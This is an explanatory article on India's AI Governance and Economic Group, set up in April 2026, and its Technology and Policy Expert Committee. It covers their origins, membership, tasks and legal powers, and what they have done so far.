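# India's AI Governance and Economic Group: membership, powers and work since April 2026

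## How India came to set up a central AI body

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) is an inter-ministerial body for coordinating the Indian government's policy on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created it on 13 April 2026, and the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it. Digital India's official notice, *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, calls the group the government's "central institutional mechanism" for AI policy.

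Several proposals for a central AI body preceded the AI Governance and Economic Group. In July 2023, India's telecom regulator recommended an AI authority with its own legal powers. In November 2025, a committee of specialists and officials instead recommended a small group to coordinate the ministries. In January 2026, the finance ministry's economists proposed a council to set the pace of AI adoption because they were worried about jobs. The IT ministry (MeitY) combined the proposals for a coordinating group and an economic council, but did not adopt the one for an independent authority.

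### MeitY, the regulators and the space between them

MeitY is responsible for information technology, electronics and most internet law. It administers the Information Technology Act of 2000, which sets the duties of online platforms, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It also runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main programme for building an AI industry. The cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion) over five years. The money goes to seven areas: computing power, home-grown models, datasets, applications, skills, finance for startups, and safe and trusted AI.

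*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, includes a breakdown of that budget, which gives a fair idea of the government's priorities. Computing power takes 44% of the total. The pillar for safe and trusted AI, under which MeitY has launched an AI Safety Institute, gets 20.46 crore rupees, or about 0.2%. By early 2026 the mission was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, for under 65 rupees an hour, compared with a rate abroad that MeitY put at more than 200.

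MeitY has much less say outside its own field. The Reserve Bank of India supervises banks, the Securities and Exchange Board of India supervises the stock markets, and other authorities supervise insurers and telecom companies. These regulators work under their own acts of Parliament and don't report to MeitY. Ministries such as health, home affairs and agriculture also write the rules for their own fields.

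AI fits this arrangement badly because the same technology is used in every domain. The main policy document on the subject, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), gives several examples. A model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, which Indian health law forbids doctors to disclose because families have used the knowledge for sex selection. A deepfake that impersonates someone falls under both the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The department that handles industry and internal trade deals with whether developers may train models on copyrighted books, and it set up its own committee in April 2025. The Reserve Bank and the finance ministry oversee banks' use of AI. The *Guidelines* noted that India had no lead regulator for emerging technologies and that its existing regulators had limited capacity.

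### The telecom regulator's proposal of 2023

One early proposal for a remedy came from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which regulates only telecoms and broadcasting. In June 2019 the Department of Telecommunications had asked it how AI and big data could improve service quality, spectrum management and network security. TRAI published a consultation paper in August 2022, received comments from 22 organisations and held an online hearing in February 2023. In its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023), dated 20 July, TRAI went well beyond the department's question. It reasoned that AI would affect health, finance, transport, education and farming as much as telecoms, so a framework for telecoms alone would make little sense, and it proposed a common one for all sectors.

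TRAI's central proposal was an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. It wanted the government to create this independent statutory authority "immediately" and have it frame regulations on AI, as Telangana Today reported in *TRAI moots setting up of statutory authority immediately* (2023). An act of Parliament would have established the authority and defined its powers. According to a summary in Legal 500, a guide to the legal profession, the rules were to be based on risk, with legally binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people. TRAI also proposed a multi-stakeholder body alongside the authority, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Releases Recommendations on AI and Big Data in Telecom Sector*, and wanted MeitY to become the administrative ministry for AI, as Broadcast and CableSat reported. To save time, the government could rename a data council that TRAI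 had recommended earlier, according to *TRAI recommends formation of independent authority to regulate AI*.

TRAI can advise the government on such matters but cannot require it to act. More than two years later, Ravindran's committee still described the lack of a lead regulator as a feature of the Indian system and did not ask for one.

### The India AI Governance Guidelines

Meanwhile, in 2023, the government set up a high-level advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, its most senior science official. The group formed a subcommittee on AI governance whose members included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions from public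 bodies, universities, companies, industry associations and individuals.

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the responses and write the final text. Ghosh and Sharma were also members, so three people who had worked on the draft also judged the objections to it. The other members were mostly officials of MeitY and the IndiaAI Mission, along with a technology lawyer, a policy researcher and a telecom official. No member came from the labour ministry or a sector regulator.

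MeitY released the result, the India AI Governance Guidelines, on 5 November 2025, the date the parliamentary committee gives. Some later articles date the document to the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. The mistake may well come from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), whose backgrounder of 15 February, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), described the Guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026".

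The Guidelines bind nobody. They start from seven principles, or "sutras", which the committee adapted from a report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank committee had published in August 2025:

- **Trust is the foundation.** Without trust in the technology, its makers and its supervisors, people won't adopt AI at scale.
- **People first.** Humans should, as far as possible, keep final control over AI systems.
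- **Innovation over restraint.** All other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
- **Fairness and equity.** Developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, least of all against marginalised groups.
- **Accountability.** Responsibility should depend on what a company does in the chain from developer to user, on the risk of harm and on the care it is supposed to take.
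- **Understandable by design.** Users and regulators should get explanations of how a system works, within the limits of what is technically feasible.
- **Safety, resilience and sustainability.** Systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of trouble and use resources sparingly.

Most governments would accept six of these principles. The third is the distinctive one, but it favours only responsible innovation, and only when other considerations balance out. The committee left it to whoever applies the principle to decide how often they do.

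From the principles the committee moved to recommendations in six areas.

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Wider access to data and computing power; tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI |
| Capacity building | Training for officials, regulators, police and the public |
| Policy and regulation | A review of existing laws, then targeted amendments, for example on copyright and on the legal status of AI developers |
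| Risk mitigation | A method of assessing risk that suits Indian conditions; a national database of AI incidents; voluntary commitments by firms |
| Accountability | Liability in proportion to a firm's function, the risk and the care it took; complaint channels for people whom AI harms |
| Institutions | A coordinating group, an expert committee and a properly funded safety institute |

The committee thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Vaishnaw had begun to shift that position by October 2026, when he said that AI must be regulated, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He promised a consultation paper, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was late.

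With no new law or regulator planned, the existing ones had to work together. The committee therefore proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group (AIGG) that could take decisions. The group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, see that firms comply with Indian law, oversee national AI initiatives, promote useful applications, and study new risks and gaps in the law. Sector regulators would remain responsible for enforcement.

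The Guidelines also include a suggested membership list, which the committee called illustrative. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair the group. The other members would be MeitY, the ministries of home and external affairs, the departments of science and telecommunications, NITI Aayog, and many regulators, including TRAI, the competition authority, the data protection board and the Reserve Bank. The list left out the finance and labour ministries. A group with this membership would have known more about security, data and telecoms than about employment.

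The two other institutions were to support the group. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would brief it on new AI capabilities, risks and developments abroad. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and supply technical evidence. The action plan listed creating the AIGG first among its short-term steps but gave no date.

### The economists' case for a second body

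Less than three months after MeitY released the Guidelines, the finance ministry approached AI from the perspective of the labour market. Its annual report on the economy, the Economic Survey, went to Parliament on 29 January 2026 with a chapter on AI, chapter 14, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*.

The ministry's economists argued that AI makes capital more productive relative to labour, above all in office work, and that firms that want to cut costs will adopt it quickly. They said many of the exposed tasks lie at the low-value end of the service sector. In a country with abundant labour, they argued, fast and unplanned adoption could raise output while pushing people out of work faster than the economy can find them new jobs, but holding AI back could leave firms stuck at low productivity. They concluded that India had to adopt AI but should choose how fast, and that it needed an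 institution to set the pace.

They called it the AI Economic Council. One of its most urgent duties would be to work with private firms on a ten-year roadmap showing which kinds of jobs AI would affect, where in the country job losses would concentrate, and in how many jobs AI would replace workers or help them do their work. The government could then use the roadmap to plan schooling and retraining. The economists also asked the council to protect what they called "human intelligence". They cited two studies that linked reliance on AI for writing and creative work to weaker critical thinking, and they feared that for students who had chatbots write their essays, the harm would last into their working lives.

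Five principles were to guide the council. AI adoption must serve human welfare, and each major deployment must show a credible path to a net benefit. Policy must allow for the fact that Indians often work informally and with little social protection, so the effect on labour must be assessed beforehand. Adoption should proceed in phases, with AI uses sorted into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". Skills policy should have the same standing as technology policy. There should also be firm rules against abuses such as surveillance of workers and discrimination by algorithm.

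The third principle, "Sequencing over Speed", is hard to reconcile with "Innovation over Restraint". Ravindran's committee expected wide adoption to raise productivity, and higher productivity to bring growth and jobs. The economists thought higher productivity might not have that effect, though they granted that early studies had found little disruption so far. They also wanted transparency reports from companies and the registration of AI products, so that the government could follow how fast AI was spreading. By contrast, the committee had advised regulators to avoid licences, mandatory approvals and other heavy compliance unless they were necessary.

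The two documents agree on much else. The economists also wanted sector regulators to supervise AI and rejected a single law for all of it. They praised the proposed AIGG as a strong foundation, but described their own council as "separate from the Governance Council". Their proposal was much less developed than the one for the AIGG, since the box introducing the council set out principles without naming a chair, members or a legal basis.

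### The MPs' report and the order of April 2026

Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, a panel of MPs from both houses chaired by Nishikant Dubey, heard from officials about AI from January 2025 to January 2026. It presented its report on 30 March 2026, two weeks before MeitY created the new group.

At their first hearing, on 9 January 2025, MPs raised the idea of an inter-ministerial committee to oversee the use of AI. Their final recommendations did not propose a central AI body, and asked only that MeitY handle coordination, standard-setting, "stringent monitoring" and accountability. Members also brought up job displacement at that first hearing, and the agriculture ministry later told them that farmers' doubts about AI included the fear that machines would replace manual labour. The final recommendations cover scholarships, university courses,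 research fellowships and AI laboratories, but do not address people who lose their work.

The MPs went further on law than MeitY's committee or the finance ministry. They urged the government to explore "comprehensive legislation" against the misuse of AI and to consider age limits for certain platforms. Officials had told them that the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act, was still being prepared, and the MPs hoped Parliament would pass it soon.

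The AIGEG originated within the government and owes little to Parliament. MeitY set it up with an office memorandum, a written administrative order that needs no vote. According to the official account in Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy*, the group gives formal effect to the recommendations of both the Guidelines and the Economic Survey. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from an association of privacy professionals, describes the group as India's first formal, top-level inter-ministerial body for coordinating AI policy.

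If adopting AI quickly conflicts with protecting jobs, the merger helps by making ministers and officials settle the matter in one body. But the economists' separate council would have been somewhat independent of MeitY, whose role under the Guidelines is to promote AI adoption. In the merged body, the minister responsible for adoption also chairs the discussion of whether to slow it down.

The wording of the orders suggests that the Guidelines had more influence on the group than its other source did. The first tasks in MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), on coordinating policy and holding firms to account, repeat the Guidelines' list for the AIGG almost word for word. In the companion order, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*, the experts' first duty is to advise the "AI Governance Group", which is the November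 2025 name, without the word "Economic".

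## Who sits on the group, what it may do and how it works

The AIGEG is based on a short office memorandum, which Ashma Gandhi, a deputy secretary at MeitY, signed on 13 April 2026 with the minister's approval. The memorandum contains little beyond lists of ten members and nine tasks. The government announced the group three days later in a statement that gave it a higher rank than the memorandum does. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* quotes the statement's phrase "apex inter-ministerial body".

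### The ten seats

MeitY assigned the seats to offices, so whoever takes over the job also takes over the seat.

| Seat | What the office brings | On the Guidelines' list for the AIGG? |
|---|---|---|
| Minister for Electronics and IT (chair) | Control of MeitY and a voice in government at the highest level | MeitY was, but without a minister |
| Minister of state for Electronics and IT (vice-chair) | A second politician who can speak for MeitY in Parliament | As above |
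| Principal Scientific Adviser | Scientific advice across ministries | Yes, as chair |
| Chief Economic Adviser | Analysis of growth and jobs; the Economic Survey | No |
| Chief executive of NITI Aayog | Long-range planning and links with state governments | Yes |
| Secretary, telecommunications | Networks, spectrum and telecom security | Yes |
| Secretary, economic affairs | The budget and economic policy | No |
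| Secretary, science and technology | Public funding of research | Yes |
| Representative of the National Security Council Secretariat | Assessment of security threats | No |
| Secretary, MeitY (convener) | The ministry's staff and the IndiaAI Mission | Yes |

MeitY holds three of the ten seats, those of chair, vice-chair and convener. The chair is its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who also runs the railways and the information and broadcasting ministries, and the vice-chair is Jitin Prasada, as IAPP reported. The convener is MeitY's secretary, its most senior civil servant. In Indian committees the convener usually calls the meetings and prepares the agenda, so MeitY will probably decide what the group discusses as well as lead the discussion.

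Vaishnaw and Prasada are the only politicians in the group. The other members are officials and advisers, and the three secretaries from outside MeitY work for ministers who are not members. The secretary for economic affairs, for example, can argue for the finance ministry's view but can't commit the finance minister to something the minister opposes.

The finance ministry nevertheless benefited from the merger, as it has two seats on the combined body. The Chief Economic Adviser, whose office writes the Economic Survey and wanted a separate council, holds one, and the secretary for economic affairs holds the other.

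The *India AI Governance Guidelines* listed fourteen institutions as members, whereas the AIGEG's ten seats go to seven. Five institutions are on both lists: MeitY, the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, NITI Aayog and the departments of telecommunications and science. MeitY added the finance ministry and the National Security Council Secretariat, which supports the government's main forum on security. It dropped the home and external affairs ministries and all seven regulators and similar bodies, including the Reserve Bank, the Securities and Exchange Board, the Indian Council of Medical Research and the University Grants Commission, which oversees universities.

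There is a decent argument for leaving the regulators out. Ravindran's committee wanted a small group, and a body with all fourteen institutions plus the economists would hardly have been small. Regulators may also prefer some distance. Parliament gave the Reserve Bank its own powers partly so that it could take unpopular decisions, and a seat on a group chaired by the IT minister would fit poorly with that purpose. The memorandum does not stop the convener from inviting a regulator when its field comes up.

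But an invitation is less useful than membership. A member can expect to receive the papers and can object before the group settles on a position, while a guest depends on MeitY to notice that the subject concerns them. MeitY sent copies of the memorandum only to the members and its own offices, which doesn't suggest that it was thinking much about regulators at the start.

It is harder to explain why the foreign and home ministries have no seat. The group is supposed to develop India's position on AI governance, and its expert committee will provide input on international forums, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The foreign ministry would have to argue for that position abroad. The home ministry is responsible for central policing policy, including the response to cybercrime. The National Security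 Council Secretariat can warn the group about a threat, but it does not run police forces.

The labour and skills ministries were missing from the committee's list too. That mattered less in November 2025, when the proposed body had no duties concerning employment, than it does now that the AIGEG has three. The labour ministry keeps e-Shram, the national register of informal workers, and the skills ministry runs many of the central government's training schemes. The group will need both ministries to identify workers at risk and help them. The Chief Economic Adviser can analyse the labour market but doesn't run a retraining programme.

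MeitY also replaced the proposed chair, the Principal Scientific Adviser, with a minister. The Adviser has no large ministry to defend and would have been fairly neutral, but would have had little power to make a reluctant department cooperate. A minister is less neutral but can take a dispute to cabinet colleagues and put a ministry's staff to work on whatever the group decides.

### Nine tasks from two documents

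The memorandum does not cite the Guidelines or the Economic Survey, but its wording shows what MeitY took from each.

| Task | Source | How close is the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordinate policy across ministries, departments and regulators, and oversee issues that cross sectors | Guidelines, list of AIGG functions | Identical |
| 2. Review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines to make firms answerable under local law | Guidelines, same list | Identical |
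| 3. Oversee national AI governance initiatives, public and private | Guidelines, same list | Identical |
| 4. Promote responsible innovation and beneficial uses in key sectors | Guidelines, same list | Identical |
| 5. Study new risks, regulatory gaps and the need to amend laws | Guidelines, same list | Identical |
| 6. Develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance | Guidelines, sentence proposing the AIGG | Identical |
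| 7. Prepare a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment, with its effects on jobs | Survey, passage on the AI Economic Council | Close, with changes |
| 8. Sort AI uses into classes such as deploy, pilot and defer | Survey, third principle for the council | Close, with changes |
| 9. Assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them | Survey, second principle for the council | Condensed |

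The first six tasks follow the Guidelines, although only five come from the list of functions that Ravindran's committee wrote. MeitY based the sixth on the committee's general description of what the AIGG was for. That description also called the group "permanent" and a "decision-making body", but MeitY's memorandum uses neither term.

MeitY made more changes to the last three tasks, some of them significant. The Economic Survey proposed that the council work on the roadmap with "private sector firms". MeitY widened this to "industry and other stakeholders", which allows for trade unions, universities and state governments. The Survey also called for identifying where in the country "displacement", meaning job losses, would be most concentrated. The group must instead show the geographical concentration of "impacts", which could include gains in some cities.

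The economists had written that the council "may be empowered to classify" AI uses. MeitY kept the task of classifying but dropped the word "empowered", perhaps only to shorten the sentence. As a result, the group can put a use in the "defer" class but has no stated power to make a company or ministry wait. MeitY also wrote "categories such as", so the group can choose other classes.

The most telling omission is in the ninth task, which leaves out India's limited safety nets. The economists had listed these among four features of Indian labour that AI policy had to take into account, and MeitY kept the other three, which were widespread informality, uneven skills and regional variation. A plan that took limited safety nets seriously would have to deal with how people live between jobs and who pays for it. Nobody has told the group to take this up, though it can still do so under transition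 plans.

More important still, none of the nine tasks is to set the pace of AI adoption, which was the economists' main reason for wanting a council. The closest is the "defer" class, which the group could use to slow adoption in particular fields if it were worried about jobs. But if it wanted adoption everywhere, it could complete all nine tasks without considering whether the pace was too fast. The tasks also omit the economists' demand that each major deployment show a credible path to a net benefit.

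MeitY set no deadlines for the tasks and did not rank them. The memorandum has no rules on how often members meet, how many must attend, how they settle disagreements or whether they publish anything. It also doesn't provide for a secretariat or subcommittees, so the daily work presumably falls to MeitY.

### What an office memorandum can do

MeitY could create the group by office memorandum because the constitution lets the central executive act on subjects Parliament could legislate on. But the AIGEG faces fairly tight limits, because an executive order can't override a statute and the government needs a law before it can restrict people's rights or punish them.

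If the group concluded that banks should hold off on letting AI approve loans by itself, it could not order the Reserve Bank to forbid the practice. The Reserve Bank of India Act allows the central government to give the Reserve Bank directions in the public interest after consulting its governor, and the telecom regulator's statute has a comparable provision on questions of policy. An office memorandum doesn't transfer those powers to a committee. For banks, the finance ministry would normally take the lead, and governments have treated formal directions to the Reserve Bank as a last resort. In practice, the group would have to persuade the Reserve Bank directly or persuade the finance ministry to press it to act.

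The group can't fine a company either. A penalty needs a statute that sets out the duty and names the body that may punish a breach. Parliament has given such powers to the Data Protection Board for personal data and to the Competition Commission for anti-competitive conduct. The AIGEG has no such powers, and its second task, on holding firms accountable, is only to review mechanisms and issue guidelines.

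The group also has to rely on MeitY or another ministry to spend money, because the memorandum gives it no budget and the government can spend only what Parliament has approved for ministries and departments. According to Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026), a news report of 29 April, unnamed senior officials nevertheless expected the group to steer most of the funding to a few uses of AI in health, farming and education that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months. They also expected it to "push for" a legal framework for AI companies, which is about as much as a body without legislative power can do.

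On their own, the group's guidelines would have no more legal force than the document of November 2025, but an amendment proposed by MeitY could change that for online intermediaries, meaning services such as social networks that carry other people's content. According to the *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) by the law firm AZB & Partners, the amendment would require intermediaries to follow MeitY's written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their legal duties. A company that ignored them could lose its "safe harbour", which protects it from liability for what its users post.

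If the government adopts the draft, MeitY could reissue the group's agreed guidelines as its own and put considerable pressure on platforms. But MeitY would have to state the legal basis of each instruction and the class of intermediaries it covers, and a company that only sells an AI model to hospitals may not be an intermediary. Public comments on the draft closed on 7 May 2026, and AZB & Partners still listed it as a draft in July.

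An authority with its own statute, such as the one TRAI proposed in 2023, would differ from the AIGEG. Parliament could let it write binding rules, demand documents, inspect companies and fine them. It could have its own staff and funds, and companies could challenge it in court if it went beyond its act. MeitY created the AIGEG by memorandum and can change its membership or abolish it the same way, but a minister could not abolish a statutory authority by memorandum.

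A cabinet committee consists of ministers chosen by the prime minister. It couldn't fine companies either, but its decisions would commit the government, subject to review by the full cabinet. That authority matters because the government's rules of business require departments to agree before one of them acts on a matter that concerns several. If they can't agree, the decision goes to the cabinet or to someone acting with its authority. The AIGEG has politicians from only one ministry, so it can't impose a settlement if MeitY and the finance ministry disagree about AI and jobs, though it is a good place to discover the disagreement and sometimes to work out a compromise.

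### Is a light body enough?

The best argument for the memorandum is that it worked quickly. MeitY created the group a little over five months after it released the Guidelines and less than eleven weeks after the Economic Survey came out. More than three years after TRAI proposed a statutory authority, the government has still not set it up. A new authority can take years even after Parliament passes a law. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023, but the government brought the provisions on the Data Protection Board into force only in November 2025. AI models change a great deal in that time, so a statute that fixed an authority's powers in 2023 might have needed amending before the authority had hired its staff.

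The government makes a similar case on its AI portal, IndiaAI, promising faster coordination and clearer decisions while regulators keep their roles in their own fields. Two ministries may write conflicting rules because neither knows what the other is doing, or neglect a problem because each assumes the other is handling it. Many coordination failures are of this kind, unrelated to legal powers, and regular meetings of senior officials can fix them. Once the members agree, they can act through the powers of their own departments. For example, the secretary for telecommunications doesn't need the AIGEG's permission or a new law to change how the telecom department buys AI systems.

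The government can also influence companies without punishing them. In its proposals on data, the Economic Survey argued that the state's most effective tool is control over access. The government could require companies to meet certain standards before they receive public datasets, join national AI programmes, test products in regulatory sandboxes or sell to public bodies. MeitY already runs the IndiaAI Mission, which offers subsidised computing power, so the group's chair controls some of the access that companies want. A startup that trains its model on the mission's processors could care more about the conditions for using them than about a distant threat of a fine.

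This leverage is weakest over the companies that may pose the largest risks. A foreign developer with its own data centres doesn't need India's subsidised chips, and a profitable company that replaces its clerks with software may never apply for a public dataset. Voluntary coordination inside government is similarly limited, because it works well only when the members want roughly the same thing, and MeitY and the finance ministry may disagree on the pace of adoption.

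The lack of a statute also makes the AIGEG hard to hold to account. A statute would normally require it to publish annual reports and accounts, but it has no such duty. Parliament can still question MeitY about the group. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology called in officials several times for its inquiry into AI, and it could do the same for the AIGEG. But MPs would have to ask for information, and without deadlines or published plans they would have little to judge the answers by.

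On balance, the memorandum was a sensible way to start but looks inadequate as a permanent arrangement. The group can map risks, share information and prepare a law without statutory powers. It would need stronger legal or political backing once it asks a regulator or a company to take on a burden it doesn't want. That backing could come from a cabinet decision, a regulator's own rules or an act of Parliament. Adding the labour and skills ministries would take only another memorandum.

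### Has the group met?

Government announcements and news coverage up to early December 2026 give no date for a meeting of the AIGEG and mention no minutes, guideline, roadmap or list of classified AI uses in its name. The news coverage also mentions no parliamentary answer about its meetings, though Parliament's records of written answers may contain one.

How often the group has met, if at all, is unknown. Committees of Indian officials often meet in private, and the memorandum does not require this one to announce its meetings or publish its papers. The members could have met several times, or dealt with business by correspondence, without any public record of it.

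The group's leading members have publicly dealt with matters within its remit, but while speaking for the ministry or the government. IAPP reported that on 9 July S. Krishnan, who convenes the group as MeitY's secretary, said the government would hold discussions with interested parties and begin drafting AI regulation. Studying the need for legal amendments is the group's fifth task. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper within a month and said he would ask "the department" to produce it, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that MeitY has since attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

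The group may have discussed the paper before Vaishnaw announced it, or may be waiting to comment on a draft. But the wording is consistent with how MeitY set up the group. The ministry has the staff and legal powers, and it can consult the public on a new law whether or not the AIGEG has met.

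## The expert committee that advises the group

Most members of the AIGEG are administrators with other full-time jobs and can't follow every new AI model themselves. To brief them, MeitY created the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) in a separate office memorandum, also dated 13 April 2026. It announced the committee on 18 April, according to IANS's *MeitY forms tech policy panel to guide AI governance group* (2026). NeGD's official notice, *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*, calls TPEC a "standing expert advisory body", so MeitY presumably means it to last. But the memorandum gives it no staff, budget or meeting schedule.

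### Six seats

MeitY gave one seat to its own secretary, two to professors and three to industry bodies.

| Seat | Background |
|---|---|
| Secretary, MeitY (chair) | Currently S. Krishnan |
| Balaraman Ravindran, Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras | Machine-learning researcher who led the drafting of the Guidelines |
| Rajat Moona, IIT Gandhinagar | Computer scientist and director of the institute |
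| Representative of NASSCOM | The National Association of Software and Service Companies, which represents software and IT services firms |
| Representative of DSCI | The Data Security Council of India, an industry body for data protection and cybersecurity |
| Representative of MAIT | The Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology, which represents hardware makers |

Krishnan, a career civil servant, joined the Indian Administrative Service in 1989 and was a senior official in Tamil Nadu's industries department before he came to MeitY, according to CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*. He was still MeitY's secretary on 31 October 2026, when he launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). If he leaves, his successor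 as secretary will take over as chair.

MeitY named the two professors but not the representatives of the three associations. The memorandum doesn't specify who chooses them, how long they serve or whether they must declare business interests. NASSCOM founded the Data Security Council, so two of the three industry seats belong to closely related organisations.

### How advice reaches the group

TPEC has six tasks:

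1. Provide expertise that helps the group do its work effectively.
2. Brief the group on questions of AI policy that matter to the whole country.
3. Give input on new AI capabilities.
4. Identify possible risks and gaps in regulation.
5. Track AI policy around the world.
6. Give input on India's AI diplomacy.

MeitY took all six from the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which set out a general purpose for the committee and four subjects for its briefings. The order uses the old name, "AI Governance Group", but this has little practical effect because the two memoranda have the same date and file number and the official announcement names the AIGEG.

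MeitY's failure to update the tasks matters more. The AIGEG has to write a ten-year roadmap, sort AI uses by readiness and assess AI's effects on jobs, but TPEC's tasks mention none of this. The first task is broad enough for the group to ask TPEC for help with all three, but the committee has no seat for an economist.

MeitY also left out two assignments that Ravindran's drafting committee had in mind. One was to help the group review the rules on content authentication, the ways to tell whether a picture or recording is genuine or AI-generated. The other was to work with the police and the AI Safety Institute on using reports of AI incidents to protect telecom networks, power grids and nuclear plants. TPEC could take up either under its task of identifying risks, but it isn't required to.

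The government says the AIGEG sets the direction and TPEC supports it by "translating technical and policy issues into actionable insights" (Daily Excelsior, *Govt sets up committee for expert advisory support*). Suppose hospitals start using a new model to write discharge letters, and it is unclear whether the hospital or the developer is liable for mistakes. TPEC could explain how often the model makes mistakes and point out the gap in the law. Its chair, the MeitY secretary, would then take the advice to the AIGEG, which he also convenes. If the group agreed that the law needed changing, MeitY or the health ministry would have to start that work.

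The secretary's two roles are useful because he knows what the group is about to discuss and can ask the experts for advice in time, and his ministry can turn their advice into draft rules. TPEC also has a powerful official as its chair, whereas many expert committees write good reports that no such official reads.

But he can also filter what the group hears. He runs the ministry that funds AI through the IndiaAI Mission, and he works for the minister who chairs the AIGEG. If the experts said that models built with the mission's money weren't ready for public hospitals, their chair would be partly responsible for the programme they were criticising. He might well pass the criticism on in full, but if he didn't, the experts would have no formal way to reach the group, since neither memorandum entitles them to attend its meetings or send it papers directly.

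The group doesn't depend entirely on TPEC, because the Principal Scientific Adviser and the Chief Economic Adviser are members and have their own staff. Still, MeitY could fix most of the problem by sending TPEC's advice in writing to all ten members, along with any disagreements among the experts. The group doesn't have to ask for advice, reply to it or publish it.

### Industry's half of the committee

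The Guidelines recommended a small group of people with experience in fields such as frontier research, engineering and data science, law and public policy, public administration, and national security. The two professors cover research and engineering, and the secretary covers public administration. The Data Security Council has expertise in cybersecurity, but it is not a police force or an intelligence agency. For other security questions, the AIGEG can turn to its own member from the National Security Council Secretariat.

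The clearest gap in TPEC's expertise is law. The committee is supposed to find gaps in regulation, but MeitY reserved no seat for a lawyer. Ravindran knows the legal issues from his work on the Guidelines, but he had a technology lawyer and a policy researcher on the Guidelines committee to help him. An association could send a lawyer as its representative, but that lawyer would speak for the association's members.

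The Guidelines did not provide for industry associations, labour economists, or civil society groups such as consumer organisations and trade unions. The lack of a labour economist matters more now because the AIGEG has duties on employment. The Chief Economic Adviser can bring in labour economists from his own office, but nobody is on TPEC to ask how a new AI capability would affect workers.

The associations' three seats are worrying for two main reasons. Their members would have to pay to comply with many of the rules TPEC might suggest, so they have an interest in finding few gaps. Some of NASSCOM's members also employ large numbers of people in programming and customer support, which AI could partly take over. These companies probably know better than anyone how quickly that is happening, but they may prefer not to alarm their staff or the government.

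On the other hand, companies often learn how a model behaves in everyday use long before academics publish their findings. An industry association speaks for many firms and is less likely than a single company to promote one product. Interests within the industry also differ, since a server maker gains when customers buy more AI, while an outsourcing firm might lose contracts as a result. A committee of six can also meet at short notice, which is useful when the subject changes quickly.

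In June 2026, NASSCOM held a closed-door consultation with a project of the UN human rights office on putting AI principles into practice, according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). Officials, academics and civil society groups took part along with companies. NASSCOM argued, reasonably, that rules should be "workable on the ground" in countries with limited resources. However, a rights group that attends such an event can't check whether its objections reach TPEC.

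TPEC could add a lawyer and someone from a union or consumer group and, with eight members, still be smaller than the AIGEG, so the need for a small committee doesn't really explain their absence. The present members seem well suited to explaining what a new model can do, but they are a much less balanced group for advising on what the law should require of companies.

### What TPEC has done so far

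When MeitY created the committee, IAPP predicted in its bulletin that the committee's work would shape how India regulates AI, what companies must do to comply and how the country presents itself in international negotiations. There is no public sign of this yet, and official announcements and news coverage up to early December 2026 mention no TPEC meeting, briefing, report or change in membership. The committee is free to meet in private or advise the secretary informally, and may have done so.

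TPEC would be an obvious source of advice for the consultation paper on AI regulation that Vaishnaw promised in October, since the paper should deal with gaps in the law. MeitY hasn't said whether TPEC is contributing.

TPEC's task on diplomacy may also be difficult because India had no single written strategy linking technology with foreign policy as of October 2026. A parliamentary committee was surprised to find this, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026). The experts can tell the group what other governments are doing about AI, but advising on India's response is harder if the government hasn't written down what it wants.

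### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

TPEC's members can assess test results, but the committee has no laboratory for testing models. The Guidelines assigned testing to the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

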